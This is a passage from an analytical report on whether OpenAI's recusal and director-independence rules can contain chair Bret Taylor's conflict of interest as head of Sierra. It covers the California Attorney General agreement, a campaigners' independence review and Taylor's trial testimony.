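They probably did not, at least on a narrow count, because Presence was not yet on sale. A broader count would include what businesses such as the payments company Klarna paid OpenAI for models to run support agents they had built themselves. OpenAI does not publish that figure, and lawyers could argue over whether to include it, since Sierra sells finished agents rather than access to models.

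From January 2027, the calculation will use sales from 2026, when Presence was on the market for about five months. If OpenAI's revenue for that year were $30 billion, the 2% limit would be $600 million, one and a half times Sierra's annual recurring revenue in October. Presence could bring in as much as Sierra's whole business and the overlap would still be exempt. Section 8 therefore allows an overlap that is minor for OpenAI even if it threatens Sierra's survival, but that threat would give Taylor a private interest in the matter.

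The law also allows someone who properly took up posts at two companies to keep both for a year after the companies begin to compete. If the overlap began with the launch of Presence, that year would end in July 2027.

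## Whether recusal and independence rules can contain the conflict

While Taylor keeps both posts, OpenAI relies on recusal and on a rule that most of its directors must be independent. It has committed to both but has published little about how it applies them.

### The conflict-of-interest policy

When OpenAI announced the results of the WilmerHale review in March 2024, it also said it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy and adopting new corporate governance guidelines. Tong and Tiwary (2024) reported that the board gave few details.

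The conflict-of-interest policy exists as a document. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) lists violations of it among the matters that people can report without retaliation. But OpenAI has not published the conflict-of-interest policy itself, so outsiders do not know who decides that a director has a conflict, or whether that director still receives the board papers on the subject. OpenAI has also not published any record of recusals, so outsiders cannot check how often Taylor has stepped aside, as he promised to do in 2024.

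For years, OpenAI said in its tax filings that it would give the public its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules on request, Wired reported in January 2024. When Wired asked for them, OpenAI supplied only a financial statement and said it no longer gave out other internal documents. Private companies usually don't release such documents, but a charity controls OpenAI.

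Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes a line from OpenAI's Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles, that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to "minimize conflicts of interest among our employees and stakeholders" that could compromise broad benefit. That is stricter than a promise to manage conflicts. Taylor would remove most of his conflict if he sold his Sierra shares and left its management, whereas recusal leaves the conflict in place and limits its effects. But the Charter does not define "minimize", and OpenAI could argue that one openly acknowledged conflict is acceptable in order to have a chair with his experience.

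### The agreement with California

OpenAI made more specific commitments in its agreement of October 27, 2025 with the California Attorney General (2025), and made matching ones to Delaware. Five of the numbered paragraphs matter most here:

- Paragraph 8: on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".
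- Paragraph 14: within a year, at least one Foundation director besides Kolter must serve only on the Foundation's board.
- Paragraph 15: a majority of the company's directors must be independent. They cannot be employees or managers, and they must have no relationship or interest that, in the judgment of the company's own board, could compromise them.
- Paragraph 16: OpenAI must have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies. The company must also have committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, each made up only of independent directors.
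- Paragraph 21: directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

Paragraph 8 bars directors from favoring Sierra or OpenAI's stockholders when they decide safety and security issues. It does not cover prices or product plans unless they raise such an issue. It also restricts a director's reasons, which nobody else can see. A director whose company needed a new model could sincerely persuade himself that releasing it served the mission.

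Paragraph 15 matters most for Taylor, because it leaves the decision about his independence to a board that he chairs. The paragraph sets no limit, such as a maximum value of business between OpenAI and a director's company, above which a director stops being independent. Two careful boards could therefore follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same chair.

The agreement applies only to OpenAI and the attorney general, and they would settle any dispute in a San Francisco court. A critic who thought the board had misjudged Taylor would probably have to persuade the attorney general to act. His office has better access to OpenAI than the public does. Under paragraph 18, senior company managers must be available to meet with the office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The office may have asked about Sierra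 at one of these meetings without anyone outside knowing.

### How many directors are independent

In September 2026, the campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the agreement point by point and rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on the requirement for an independent majority. By their count, six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

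| Director | Tie identified by Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds on OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose chat product Poe is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
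| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |

All six also sit on the company's nine-member board. If each of these ties disqualified a director, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would be independent, two short of a majority.

Not For Private Gain also gives a narrower reading, under which independence means only not being an employee or manager. OpenAI complies on that reading because eight of its nine directors are independent, with Altman the only one who works for the company. But that reading omits the other half of paragraph 15, which covers compromising relationships. Under the full text, OpenAI complies if its board has judged at least five directors to be free of such relationships. OpenAI has called Taylor independent but has not explained the standard its board used.

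The board could decide that Taylor was not independent and still comply with the independence rule. Three other directors have no listed ties, so it would need to accept only two of D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince as independent. Paragraph 15 does not require the chair to be independent, so that finding would only keep Taylor off the three committees in paragraph 16. Strictly enforcing the rule would therefore not settle whether he should remain chair.

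Those committees may well exist, but Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation of them or their members, and rated OpenAI's compliance "uncertain".

Some of the directors' ties also connect them to each other. Vince's bank, for example, buys from both Sierra and OpenAI. If that matters at all, it probably gives Taylor more reason to please Vince than the reverse, since suppliers usually need to keep their customers happy. If Taylor left the room while the board considered his independence, five of the eight remaining directors would have ties that the campaigners have listed. A strict ruling on Taylor could invite questions about those five directors' own independence.

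Stock exchanges use firmer tests, which could matter if OpenAI sells shares to the public. The New York Stock Exchange does not count a director as independent if his employer paid the listed company more than $1 million or 2% of the employer's revenue, whichever is higher, in any of the past three years. Nasdaq's limit for payments like Sierra's is $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is higher. Suppose Sierra had revenue of $250 million, OpenAI had revenue of $30 billion, and Sierra paid OpenAI $10 million. Taylor would fail the New York test, where the limit would be $5 million, but pass Nasdaq's, where it would be $1.5 billion. OpenAI might be exempt from both exchanges' requirement that a majority of directors be independent, because the Foundation controls the election of directors, but the California agreement would still apply.

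The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, goes further than questioning independence. It accuses OpenAI of "a pattern of self-dealing", which means using a position of trust to arrange deals that benefit oneself. Its examples include Sierra and a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held shares. On Sierra, it cites only Taylor's two posts and the company's status as an OpenAI "Frontier Partner", which Sierra's competitor Decagon also has. It does not identify anything Taylor did to obtain that status, so its evidence shows that he has a conflict of interest but not that he committed misconduct.

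### Christiano's appointment and the annual report

The Foundation appointed Christiano on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline in paragraph 14. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, says the appointment met the requirement but calls it the "bare minimum".

OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which suggests that someone would give up a seat on the company's board. Paragraph 14 likewise refers to a "current" Foundation director, although that could mean anyone serving when the deadline arrived. OpenAI instead recruited a new person, and every director of the company, including Taylor, kept both seats. Kolter and Christiano cannot outvote the other nine directors, but they can object on the Foundation's board without also owing a duty to the company's stockholders.

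In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that he wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He was writing about safety, but the same standard would be useful for conflicts of interest. Outsiders can currently verify that Taylor holds both posts and that OpenAI has called him independent, but they cannot verify that he has ever left a meeting because of a conflict.

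An annual report could supply some of the missing information. Paragraph 17 requires the company to report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report to name its independent directors, explain its standard for choosing them and list the members of the three committees. It also asked how directors had handled their dual loyalties and whether the Foundation's board had its own lawyers.

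No report had surfaced by early December 2026, more than thirteen months after the restructuring. The agreement gives no exact date, so OpenAI might argue that it still has until the end of the year. Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has already published its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which closes with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

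### Taylor's testimony

Taylor testified on May 11, 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), and continued the next day. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety".

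The campaigners object that this leaves out the Foundation's duty to oversee the company's safety decisions. Their criticism is reasonable, but the question was about research staff, and a director can answer it that way without denying the duty. Kolter's testimony at the same trial gives better evidence of what the Foundation does. He said its Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He reported no pushback from the company.

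No known account describes a lawyer asking Taylor about Sierra, though the full transcript may contain such a question. DW reported that he testified about a takeover offer from a group led by Musk's company xAI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Altman about his stakes in Helion and Reddit. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk had argued that Altman and Brockman betrayed OpenAI's founding purpose, so the result provides little evidence about Taylor's independence.

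### Five decisions a chair might have to leave

A chair can fully recuse himself from a decision if the other directors can identify the conflict in advance, decide without him and keep the details from him afterwards. No public record shows how OpenAI's board has handled Taylor's conflict on the five decisions below, so the answers given here are analysis.

| Decision | What Sierra has at stake | Could Taylor step out cleanly? |
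|---|---|---|
| Model prices for business customers | Its costs | Yes for a vote on prices, but not for a budget based on them |
| Launching a customer-service agent | Its own customers | No |
| The chief executive's pay | Nothing direct | Yes |
| A stock market listing | Little | Only from parts of it |
| Halting a model release on safety grounds | Access to a better model | Yes, if the safety committee decides |

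If the board ever voted on model prices or on a contract with Sierra, another director could lead the discussion and OpenAI could leave the related pages out of Taylor's papers. The budget is harder to handle this way because its revenue forecast depends on future prices. Taylor could not judge whether the forecast was realistic without seeing those prices, but if he saw them, he would know what Sierra was likely to pay next year.

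Recusal works worst for customer-service agents, where Sierra has the most to lose. A company usually decides to release a product like Presence, OpenAI's customer-service agent, over months of budgets, hiring plans and conversations with managers. Taylor could easily have sat out a vote on the release, but it is hard to say at which earlier point he should have withdrawn. And if the board excused him from an item called "new business product", he could guess that OpenAI was planning something close to Sierra's work. A broader recusal, covering all of OpenAI's agents for businesses, would hide more from him but would also remove the chair from a central part of the company's strategy. OpenAI has not said whether Taylor took part in discussions of Presence.

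A pay committee of independent directors could recommend the pay of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the board could approve it without Taylor. Sierra has no direct interest in the amount. Taylor might still want Altman's goodwill, and missing one vote a year would not remove that concern, because a chair deals with the chief executive all the time.

Sierra would probably gain or lose little if OpenAI sold shares to the public, so Taylor may not need to recuse himself from most of the work. Recusing himself would also be difficult, because preparing a listing takes months and American law can make directors personally liable for serious errors in the document that offers the shares. He could still leave the room when the board decided whether he was independent and how to describe OpenAI's business with Sierra. Listed companies generally have to disclose dealings above $120,000 in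 which a director has a material interest, so a listing could reveal model costs that Sierra might prefer to keep private.

Halting a model release could keep a better model from Sierra, but also from OpenAI's other customers, and Sierra could switch to another supplier. The Foundation's safety committee can order a halt without the full board, and OpenAI did not list Taylor as a member when it reorganized the committee in September 2024. D'Angelo, whose company also buys OpenAI's models, is a member, according to Inside Philanthropy, so keeping Taylor off the committee would not exclude every director whose company is a customer.

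Recusal would do more harm if a dangerous incident came before both full boards at short notice, because they would lose their usual chair just when they had to question managers quickly. Sierra's interest in a halt is small and shared by many other customers, so the other directors might reasonably ask Taylor to stay and hold him to paragraph 8.
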